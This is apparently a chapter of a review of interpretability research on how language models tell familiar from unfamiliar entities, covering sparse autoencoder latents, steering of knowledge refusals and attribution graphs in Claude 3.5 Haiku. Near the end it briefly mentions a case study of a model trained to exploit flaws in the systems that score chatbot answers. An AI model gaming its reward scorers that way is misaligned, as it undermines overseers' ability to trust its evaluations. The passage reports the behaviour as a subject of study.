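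A latent could also separate the two groups by luck, because the search covers every latent in every layer. Che and Li checked this on 800 entities from the original test split, which had not been used to select the latents. The known-entity latent separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an average of 0.745. The separation is therefore real, but a random unknown entity scores higher on the unknown-entity latent than a random known one only about three times in four. Che and Li used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with labels and latents derived from the base version, which may have lowered both figures.

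### Songs released after training

Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs that the models should not know, because they were released after August 2024, which the paper gives as the models' knowledge cutoff. They repeated the test in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for which another team had trained the autoencoders. They used the same method to choose a separate pair of latents for each model.

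| Share of new songs on which the latent is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

In all three models, the unknown-entity latent is active much more often than the known-entity latent. Some of the known-entity latent's activity may be correct, because new songs can share a title with older ones. Ferrando and colleagues concede that some of the titles may appear in the training data.

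In Gemma 2 2B, the two percentages add up to 59%, so neither latent was active on at least 41% of the songs. One latent can therefore be off without the other being on. If a model relied only on the unknown-entity latent to detect songs it did not know, it would miss almost half of these titles.

In the two larger models, the most general latents are also in the middle layers. The replication in Llama is the more convincing of the two because it uses a different developer's model and a different set of autoencoders.

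### Names that are easy to predict

Famous names are easy to predict. After "LeBron", "James" is a likely next token, whereas almost any surname could follow the first name of an unknown player. A latent that seems to track whether a model knows an entity might therefore only track how predictable the last token of the name is.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents just track how predictable a token is. On ordinary web text, they compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token just before reading it. The correlations were small. For the known-entity latents, they were 0.067 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.062 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.003 in Llama, and for the unknown-entity latents they were 0.000, 0.009 and 0.047, in the same order. The researchers concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the latents.

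The test is weaker than it looks because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a correlation with something that rare will be small. If the latent is treated as either on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in probability between those tokens and the rest would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The latent could therefore be active mainly on quite predictable tokens and still show a correlation of 0.067.

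Predictability explains the unknown-entity latents less well. The researchers found somewhat lower probabilities on the tokens where these latents are active, but the correlation is zero in Gemma 2 2B and slightly positive in Llama, not negative as the hypothesis predicts. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

### Whether the latents are the model's own units

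Ferrando and colleagues write in their ICLR abstract that their results show "models can have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. Another version of the abstract uses the more cautious "suggests" and "might". The stronger wording makes sense only if the latents correspond to something in the model itself. But a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on its developers' choices, such as how many latents to include.

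In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how much the number of latents matters. They compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and a larger and a smaller one for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether this improved its reconstruction of the model's activations. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured, so they could only be used to replace similar latents.

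A larger autoencoder doesn't necessarily find more basic units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. Training rewards using few latents at a time, so it favours the nine latents, even though each combines two simpler properties.

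Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The last part suggests that latents for particular people can share a component related to fame. Leask and colleagues did not examine the known-entity latent, which could be detecting a component like this or could itself combine several simpler signals.

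Autoencoders with the same dictionary size and training data may still learn different latents. Che and Li cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who found that different random starting points can lead to different latents, so it would be risky to treat latent 7,957 in layer 13 as a fixed part of Gemma.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar names can also be detected without a sparse autoencoder. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* used ordinary probes on twelve chat models from four families, with data on 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and 240 invented ones. The invented names split into about as many tokens as the real ones, so a probe could not separate the groups by counting tokens. Probes separated real from invented entities in every family. This shows that the information is in the activations before any autoencoder processes them.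 It doesn't show that the models represent familiarity in the same way, because a separate probe was trained for each model.

### Transfer to other languages and questions

A signal about an entity should persist when the words around its name change. In another experiment, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* trained probes on questions in Polish and tested them on the same questions in English, and vice versa, with the names unchanged. In six models, the probes kept 96 to 101% of their original AUROC for separating well-known entities from invented ones.

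Those tests reused entities from the probes' training data. With new entities, the probes kept 98 to 100% of their performance in Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, but only 74 to 93% in Gemma 4. Gemma 4's representation of familiarity may depend more on the language of the question, or the probes may have learned something specific to the training entities.

Writing the name in another script is a harder test. A forum post that was not peer reviewed reports this test on Gemma 2 2B with English and Arabic prompts. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features describe what the MLP computes. With English prompts, 106 features were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts. These features appeared throughout the model but were concentrated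 in layers 4 to 10, roughly where the separation scores of the sparse autoencoder latents rise.

The Arabic evidence consists of three pairs of real and invented names, and the model's predictions differed within each pair. For the Eiffel Tower, its top prediction was wrong (Dubai) but had a probability of 31.9%, while for an invented tower no continuation had a probability above 8.8%.

This is weak support for a familiarity signal shared across languages. The differences in Arabic are mainly in the output, so they don't show that the English features were also active there. With so many transcoder features to search, some would fit three real names and no invented ones by chance. Removing the 106 features affected the answers by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for removing 535 random features, although the two groups differ in size. The invented names included "Zarkon Helmfist", which a model could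 presumably distinguish from "Barack Obama" just by its unusual form.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in a chat version of Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable, and tested whether these transfer between different kinds of question. They selected latents on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a short passage that may or may not contain the answer. The best latents classified new SQuAD questions with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% for linear probes trained on the full residual stream.

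One of their other datasets tests something close to entity recognition. Each prompt mentions an article about an actor and asks whether the model knows the actor's age. The name is either that of a popular actor, such as Gerard Butler, or a made-up one, such as "Tania Scott", which combines a common first name and surname. In layer 31, a few of the SQuAD latents did well on this dataset, but the linear probe did poorly. In layer 20, nearly all the SQuAD latents and the probes failed. Other latents in that layer could separate the popular actors from the made-up names, but the researchers found them only when they used this dataset to select latents.

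So a latent that detects when a passage lacks the answer usually does not detect unfamiliar names, even though a person might describe both as not knowing. Ferrando's latents still work across very different kinds of entity, but only for questions that depend on recalling facts about a named thing. The linear probes' results also varied widely between datasets, so replacing the latents with probes would not solve the problem.

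### How much of the signal a latent carries

The separation score depends only on when a latent is active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores do not, in general, determine what happens when someone changes the latent. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some directions. Two models could give identical outputs on all of those prompts but respond differently when someone pushes their activations in one of the other directions. Every score calculated from the prompts would be the same for both models.

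Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example afterwards to make the point, but larger tests on four combinations of model and autoencoder support it. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to small changes, gave the correct direction for the effect of switching off a latent in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with only 17 to 35% for predictions based on a linear probe. The probe's figure can fall below 50% because a probe that reads only the final token predicts no effect for a latent active only on earlier tokens.

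*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction in layer 25 along which the gap between real and invented entities was 6.9 times the average gap along random directions. However, when the model read "Capital of Norlandia?", its internal prediction at that layer was "Nor", the start of the invented name, with a probability of about 99%. Removing the detection direction from the residual stream left this prediction essentially unchanged, so the clear signal that the country was fake had almost no influence on it.

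The most direct evidence on Ferrando's own latents comes from an experiment in which Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B the same question about an entity under a common name and a rare one. For example, they referred to one video game as both "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The facts about the game are the same under either name, so any difference must come from how well the model recalls them from each name. Across 500 pairs, common names raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the activation of the known-entity latent.

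Che and Li then gave the model the rare name but copied in activations from the run with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the entity's last token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly all of the difference between the two names. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The vector at that position therefore carries the information the model needs to retrieve the fact, while the latent mostly indicates that this information is present.

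Che and Li used a similar exchange to study knowledge refusals. In 148 matched pairs of questions, the model declined 27.7 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones. They transplanted a latent's ordinary value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known one, and measured how much of this difference it reproduced. They also did the reverse, to measure how much of the difference it removed. For comparison, they repeated both tests with a dense direction, the difference between the average activations of known and unknown entities.

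| What they exchanged | Share of the difference transferred to known entities | Share removed from unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had any effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The dense direction in Gemma had larger effects, so the latents capture only part of a broader difference between known and unknown entities. Much stronger changes to the unknown-entity latent do make the model decline to answer, but they push the latent far beyond its normal range.

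Even the dense directions had uneven effects. In Llama, transplanting the direction's value was almost enough to make the model treat a known entity as unknown, but removing the direction from unknown entities barely reduced refusals. Other copies of the same information may have compensated for the removal. Che and Li edited only one token position in one layer, and the small effects they measured for the latents may also understate what the latents contribute in combination with other signals.

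## What happens when the directions are changed

Che and Li found that swapping the entity latents' ordinary values between questions barely changed how often Gemma declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had already made the model decline questions about famous people, or invent facts about people who do not exist, by pushing it much harder along the same two directions.

### Steering the chat model

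Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B because Google had included examples of declining to answer in the model's fine-tuning data to reduce hallucinations. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a response as a knowledge refusal if it contained one of several stock phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". When they left the directions unchanged, the model declined to answer some of the questions about each type of entity.

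They then steered the model along each latent's direction *d*, with strength α, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The model declined almost 100% of the questions for every entity type when steered with the unknown-entity direction. Steering with the known-entity direction made it decline only slightly fewer questions than it did without steering.

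In another version of the experiment, the researchers added nothing and removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights, replacing every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − (W dᵀ) d

Here *d* is a unit row vector, and W dᵀ gives the component of each row of *W* along *d*. After this ablation, the model declined far fewer questions.

The model initially declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. When the researchers added the known-entity direction, it made up an answer instead. Adding the unknown-entity direction had the opposite effect, making the model decline a question about a well-known player.

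As a control, the researchers also steered with ten random latents, using the same layer and strength as for each entity latent.

### A signal from before fine-tuning

Both directions come from the base model. The autoencoders were trained on its activations, and Ferrando and colleagues chose the two latents using its answers. But the directions also affected how often the chat model declined to answer, a behaviour that fine-tuning encourages. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

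The simpler explanation is that the base model already had a signal for names it could recall nothing about, and that fine-tuning taught the model to decline when this signal is strong. If fine-tuning had instead created a new detector for unfamiliar names and connected it to refusals, the new detector's direction would probably be almost at right angles to the old signal's direction, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. There would then be no particular reason for pushing along the old direction to cause refusals, or for removing it to prevent them.

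Ferrando and colleagues tested refusals only in the chat model, so they can't tell whether the base model already had some of the connection between the signal and declining. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared base and fine-tuned models on a different behaviour, backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They took a direction from the activations of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to both that model and a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The reasoning model backtracked more, but the base model never did, so the model learned during fine-tuning to respond to a signal it already had.

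That study covers only one pair of models, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed. Ward and colleagues present the result mainly as proof that such reuse can happen.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, but the direction for refusing harmful requests was different. The base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the fine-tuned models.

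Knowledge refusal could resemble either case, but the signal behind it concerns factual recall, which fine-tuning seems to leave mostly intact. Du and colleagues used patching to map where Llama 3.1 8B holds the information it uses to judge simple factual statements. The maps for the base and chat versions had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. If fine-tuning doesn't change how the model recalls facts, it probably also preserves a signal about whether the model can recall them. This makes it plausible, and less surprising, that the chat model reuses the signal.

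### How a push changes attention to the name

These directions also affect retrieval. Ferrando and colleagues first located Gemma's attribute-extraction heads by patching activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones.

L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3 were two of the heads that mattered for every entity type. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", while L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". The extraction is noisy, since L18H5 also promotes "Niagara" for Leonard and "Lancaster" for the German town of Detmold.

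Both heads attend more to the last token of a name when the entity is known. The entity latents are in layers 13 and 15, early enough to influence these heads. They could do so, for example, by changing the name's key, which would change the attention score.

Let *e* be the position of the name's last token and *n* the final position. Steering changes the key at the name to

k_e,new = (x_e + αd) W_K = k_e + α d W_K

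The attention score for the name is s_e = q_n · k_e / √d_h, so if the query stays the same, the score changes by

Δ = α (q_n · d W_K) / √d_h

For a given head and query, the direction therefore raises or lowers the score depending on the sign of q_n · d W_K. To turn scores into attention weights, combine all the other positions into a single score r = log Σ_{j≠e} exp(s_j). The weight on the name is then

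A_{n,e} = exp(s_e) / (exp(s_e) + exp(r))

Suppose the name has a score of 3 and everything else has a combined score of 2. The weight on the name is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73. If steering lowers the name's score by 2, the weight becomes e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or 0.27. The name's vector may still contain all the same facts, but the head now copies them at just over a third of their earlier strength.

The effect depends on the strength of the push. If this drop of 2 came from a push five times as strong as the latent's ordinary activation, the ordinary activation would lower the score by only 0.4, which would reduce the weight from 0.73 to 0.65. The same drop in score also reduces the weight less in a head that already gives the name nearly all its attention.

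This calculation ignores normalisation, in which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Normalisation matters when the push is large. If a push is twice as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, the sum is about 2.2 times the original length. Rescaling then shrinks the original information about the entity to about 45% of its usual size. A random push of the same length would do this too, so the researchers need a random control to show that the direction itself matters.

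Ferrando and colleagues steered less strongly in their statistical tests of attention, with α = 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at the last token of the name and measured how strongly attention heads in later layers attended to the name. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction lowered attention even when the entity was known, and the known-entity direction raised it for unknown entities. They compared each direction with ten random latents on 100 prompts. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the difference was statistically significant and had the expected sign.

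| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity latent did lower attention, and the effect was significant in 9 of 10 comparisons. The general pattern therefore holds in all three models, though not always for the latent that best separates known from unknown names.

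Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether the model declines because its heads stop reading the name, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In the 9B model, the top unknown-entity latent could make the model decline a question about a famous player, although at the weaker strength it barely reduced attention. In the refusal experiments, the researchers also steered at the end of the user's message, where the direction could affect the response without any head reading the name. The attention experiments used unfinished sentences rather than questions to a chat assistant. A more direct test would be to steer the chat model while holding its attention weights at their original values, and check whether it still declined.

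### Asking the model whether it is sure

Ferrando and colleagues tested how the model answers when asked whether it knows an entity, which is different from whether it declines a question about that entity. They used the prompt "Are you sure you know the {entity_type} {entity_name}? Answer yes or no." They measured the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", so a positive number means that the model favours "Yes".

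Adding the unknown-entity direction to prompts about known entities lowered this difference. Adding the known-entity direction to prompts about unknown entities raised it only slightly. A random latent served as the comparison. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

Even without steering, Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" for unknown entities, which shows a tendency to say yes even when it cannot recall facts about the entity. Wang and Song's questionnaire could not separate such a tendency from familiarity. Steering with the entity directions shifts the answer a little, but doesn't control it the way strong steering with the unknown-entity direction controls refusals.

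### How strong the push has to be

In the refusal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used values of α between 400 and 550, chosen on a separate validation set. These values are about twice the length of the whole residual stream vector in the relevant layers. Two vectors of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, when they point in opposite directions, so the researchers moved the model's activations along a single direction by about the most that two ordinary activations could differ.

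They also published Gemma's answers when asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, as they pushed the model along one direction at a range of strengths. Barnhorst is a player from their basketball set whom the model does not know. The direction is presumably the one for unknown entities, since a moderate push turns an answer into a refusal.

| α | Response from Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
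| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | It could not find any information about a player of that name |
| 500 | It believes the question is about a professional soccer player |
| 600 | It cannot give details about his birthplace |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of his name |
| 800 to 1,000 | It believes the question is about "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |

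At α = 100, the strength used in Gemma's attention tests, the model still confabulated about Barnhorst. It first declined to answer at 200, but at 500, within the range chosen for the main experiment, it invented a sport for him. High strengths seem to have made the model lose track of his name, as well as making him seem more unfamiliar. This is only one question, however, and the average refusal rate at the chosen strengths was close to 100%.

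Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the limits of such evidence. If changing an activation changes refusals, researchers can conclude that the intervention has this effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. The model may have other mechanisms that produce refusals, and it may rarely use the one the researchers activated.

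Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that this concern is realistic. They gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector built from correct prompts made the models much more likely to give the right answer. They compared this effect with the effect of replacing the final token's activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, with those from a correct prompt.

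| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, relative to the natural difference between prompts | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Effect when scaled down to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the natural activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering vectors controlled the answer, but the natural change at the same layer had almost no effect. This shows that strong steering can succeed without reproducing what the model normally does at that layer. Shih and colleagues studied one task in each model and chose settings where steering worked well, so their results do not show how common this is. Che and Li's results raise the possibility that it also happens when the entity latents are steered.

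Random controls also can't establish that a steering vector's effect is specific to its task. In Qwen, a random direction of the same length had an effect of only 18%, but three other meaningful directions, including one built for a different task, had effects of 61 to 67%, more than the steering vector itself. The random latents in the refusal experiment are a better control than random vectors because they come from a learned dictionary, but few of them are likely to represent anything close to unfamiliarity. Latents for misspelled words or missing information would be a harder test.

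Shih and colleagues also describe what stronger evidence looks like. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the models' internal record of it. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits. A similar test for familiarity would check whether a steered model declines to give LeBron James's birth date but can still say how many words are in his name. If it declined both, the steering would only have made it more likely to refuse.

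### Removing a direction and adding its opposite

The weight-removal experiment is better evidence of what the direction normally does, because it does not require a very large push. The model refused less often when it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction, so its ordinary refusals depended on something in that direction. That something may include more than the latent, because removal affects every layer and token and also takes away part of any other signal that overlaps with the direction. This could explain why removal had a large effect while Che and Li, who changed the latent's value at one token in one layer, found almost none.

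Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects on refusals in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce them. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, so its refusal rate could have fallen substantially.

Pushing in the two directions did not have opposite effects, which suggests that familiarity isn't a single scale. Retrieval may explain part of the asymmetry. Lowering attention to a known name can cut the model off from facts, but raising attention to an unknown name can't supply facts the model doesn't have. Retrieval isn't the whole explanation, because the model can answer without any facts, as the Wilson Brown example shows.

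Another possibility is that adding the known-entity direction leaves the unknown-entity signal in place, since the two latents have separate directions. This would explain why removing the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals in Llama but adding the known-entity direction did not. It also fits the steering results in Gemma 4, where a single direction running from unfamiliar to familiar names could both cause and suppress refusals.

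Even that two-way control does not show that the model's own familiarity signal determines whether it declines to answer. To show this, according to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, researchers would have to either intervene only while the model reads the prompt and test entities they had not used to find the direction, or trace a name's effect on refusal through the signal itself.

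## The default to decline and the features that override it

In a paper published in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried to trace, feature by feature, how a name affects whether a model answers or declines. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and concluded that it declines by default. When the model acts as an assistant, features that promote declining become active whatever the question, and a familiar name or topic activates other features that suppress them. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive in its summary of the research.

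On this account, a language model can make up facts about an entity it only partly knows because the familiar name suppresses the refusal the model would otherwise give.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows which features led a model from a given prompt to a particular next token. The graph would be hard to read if its nodes were the model's neurons, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore first build a more interpretable stand-in for the model.

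They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it learns to predict what the MLPs would output, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If a^k holds the feature activations at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} W^{k→l} a^k

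The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The stand-in makes many mistakes. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was very confident. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation at the values the original computed. On that one prompt, the corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original, but it could still compute it through different steps.

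With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature has a simple linear effect on the features after it. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

Here *a_s* is the activation of the source and *w_{s→t}* is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this sum exceeds a threshold.

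Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting refusal has a threshold of 1. Features that respond to the assistant format add 3 to its input, so it is active by default. With an unfamiliar name, features that respond to such names add 2 more, for a total of 5. With a famous name, those features add nothing, and features that signal a known answer subtract 4. The total is then −1, so the refusal feature is inactive.

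A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group related features by hand. Four groups matter here:

| Features | What activates them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A prompt in the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant | Excite the can't-answer features |
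| Unknown-name | The tokens of a name and a general feature for first names | Excite the can't-answer features |
| Can't-answer | The two groups above | Promote the start of an apology |
| Known-answer | Features for a particular familiar entity | Suppress the unknown-name and can't-answer features |

The label "unknown-name" is partly an interpretation. The features are active on surnames in general, and Lindsey and colleagues named them for their role in the circuit.

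### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. They told it to answer both questions in one word.

When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". This is reasonable in a document, since a sport almost always follows those words. When asked as an assistant in a conversation, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

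The graph for Batkin contains two competing pathways. The word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports, whoever the question is about. The assistant and unknown-name features activate the can't-answer features, which promote "I", the first word of the apology. The second pathway is stronger, and "I" gets a probability of 99.7%.

For Jordan, features specific to him raise the score of "basketball", as does the general "say a sport" pathway. The Jordan features also activate the known-answer features, and both groups suppress the can't-answer features. The unknown-name and can't-answer groups are each at most 10% as active as they are for Batkin, and the model gives "basketball" a probability of 99.9%.

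To test this in the real model, the researchers set one group of features at a time to a multiple of its usual activation, with negative multiples to suppress it:

| Question about | Change | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Can't-answer features, −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features, −20× | Chess 88%, start of a refusal 1% |
| Batkin | Known-answer features, +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
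| Jordan | Can't-answer features, +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Known-answer features, −20× | 91% for a token that leads into words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Unknown-name features, +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the circuit. All three ways of weakening the refusal for Batkin produced a fabricated answer, with chess ranked first each time. Chess was also the most likely sport before any intervention, at 0.01%, so the "say a sport" pathway probably already favoured it, and the interventions only reduced the refusal that was suppressing it. This supports the earlier inference from Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads that the wording of the question alone can produce a well-formed answer.

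The model answered chess, not basketball, even though the known-answer features that the researchers strengthened are ones that Jordan's name activates. These features seem to signal that an answer is available without specifying what it is.

The last row does not fit this pattern. If unknown-name features excite the can't-answer features, strengthening the unknown-name features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan. The model did not decline, even at a strength close to breaking it, and the can't-answer features stayed at about their usual low level. Perhaps the Jordan and known-answer features suppressed the can't-answer features too strongly for the extra excitation to matter. Or the unknown-name features may have less effect than the graph indicates, although suppressing them had a large effect for Batkin.

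All the interventions were strong, between 5 and 20 times the features' usual activation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and take it as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando's steering experiments have the same problem. A change within the normal range, such as giving the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt the same activation they have for Jordan, would be better evidence of what these features do in ordinary use.

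Some of the apparent agreement between the graph and the interventions also follows from the procedure. The researchers held the activations in earlier layers at fixed values while intervening, so direct effects within those layers had to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

### A paper by Andrej Karpathy

The case of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for his work on deep learning, is less clear than those of Jordan and Batkin. When asked to name one paper by him, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write.

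Lindsey and colleagues compared this with the same question about Josh Batson, one of the paper's contributors, who is less well known. Haiku replied that Batson might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. Much as with Batkin, Assistant and unknown-name features excited the can't-answer features, and the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were inactive.

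The researchers then activated the known-answer features for Batson. At 5×, the unknown-name and can't-answer features fell to 10% or less. The model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to give a title. At 15×, both groups fell to zero, and the model described Batson as an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a made-up work on ethical decision-making in business.

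In the response at 5×, the model began with a statement about Batson instead of an apology but still declined later, so the first token does not determine whether it will decline. Either the can't-answer features became active again as it wrote, or other features can also make it decline.

For Karpathy, several of the known-answer features were active without intervention, though much more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the unknown-name and can't-answer features. When the researchers pushed the known-answer features down at −10×, the two suppressed groups recovered to 57% and 80%, and the model declined to name a paper. This is good evidence that the known-answer features helped cause the false answer.

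In its refusal, the model still wrote that Karpathy had authored many influential papers in different areas of deep learning, and asked which kind the user was interested in. So the intervention changed whether the model named a paper, but the model could still provide much of its other information about him.

In one of the published responses, the model names the ImageNet paper and then corrects itself. It says that this paper came mainly from other people, and that Karpathy is more directly associated with "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" (2015), which he did co-write. The model therefore had a correct answer but gave the wrong one first, so Lindsey and colleagues may not be quite right to describe this as a case where it recognises the name but doesn't know the answer.

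Karpathy is a half-known entity on both readings, but they place the error at different steps. If Haiku had stored no paper by Karpathy, the known-answer features should not have suppressed the refusal. If it had stored one, the question was answerable, and the error came from extraction. Haiku would then have named the ImageNet paper because it is so strongly associated with deep learning. Yu and colleagues found similar errors when an entity is more closely linked to a false answer than to the true one.

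The model declined the Batkin prompt with the known-answer features at 28% of their level for Jordan, yet it answered the Karpathy prompt with them at 16% at most. If both percentages are relative to the same level, as they appear to be, these features cannot decide the outcome alone. This is a guess, but features specific to Karpathy might suppress the refusal directly, as the Jordan features do.

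### What the graphs establish

The interventions show that the groups of features in the table can change whether Haiku answers, mostly in the direction the graph predicts. They also show that a known-answer signal contributed to one hallucination that occurred without any intervention. It is unknown how many other hallucinations arise this way, and Lindsey and colleagues claim only that "at least some" do.

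The default is less certain than its name suggests. Lindsey and colleagues infer it from the connections between assistant features and can't-answer features, which suggest that any question to the assistant would activate the latter. The same paper includes a better test of this kind of claim, in a case study of a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score chatbots' answers. A feature representing those flaws was active on all 100 short prompts in conversation format, but on only one when the researchers removed the format. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning can tie a feature to the assistant role so that it is active whatever the topic. Counting how often the can't-answer features are active across many ordinary requests would show how general the default is.

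Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish, describing these as existence proofs. The entity experiments all used only a few names and one model, which is now two years old.

Another limitation is that the graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what information moves from the name to the end of the prompt but not why the model attends to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that entity directions can change how strongly heads attend to a name. If familiarity also works this way in Haiku, an attribution graph would not show this effect.

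Cross-layer transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a few direct ones, because one feature can write to many later layers. Training can encourage this by rewarding the use of few active features. A direct edge from known-answer to can't-answer features may therefore represent a longer process in the real model.

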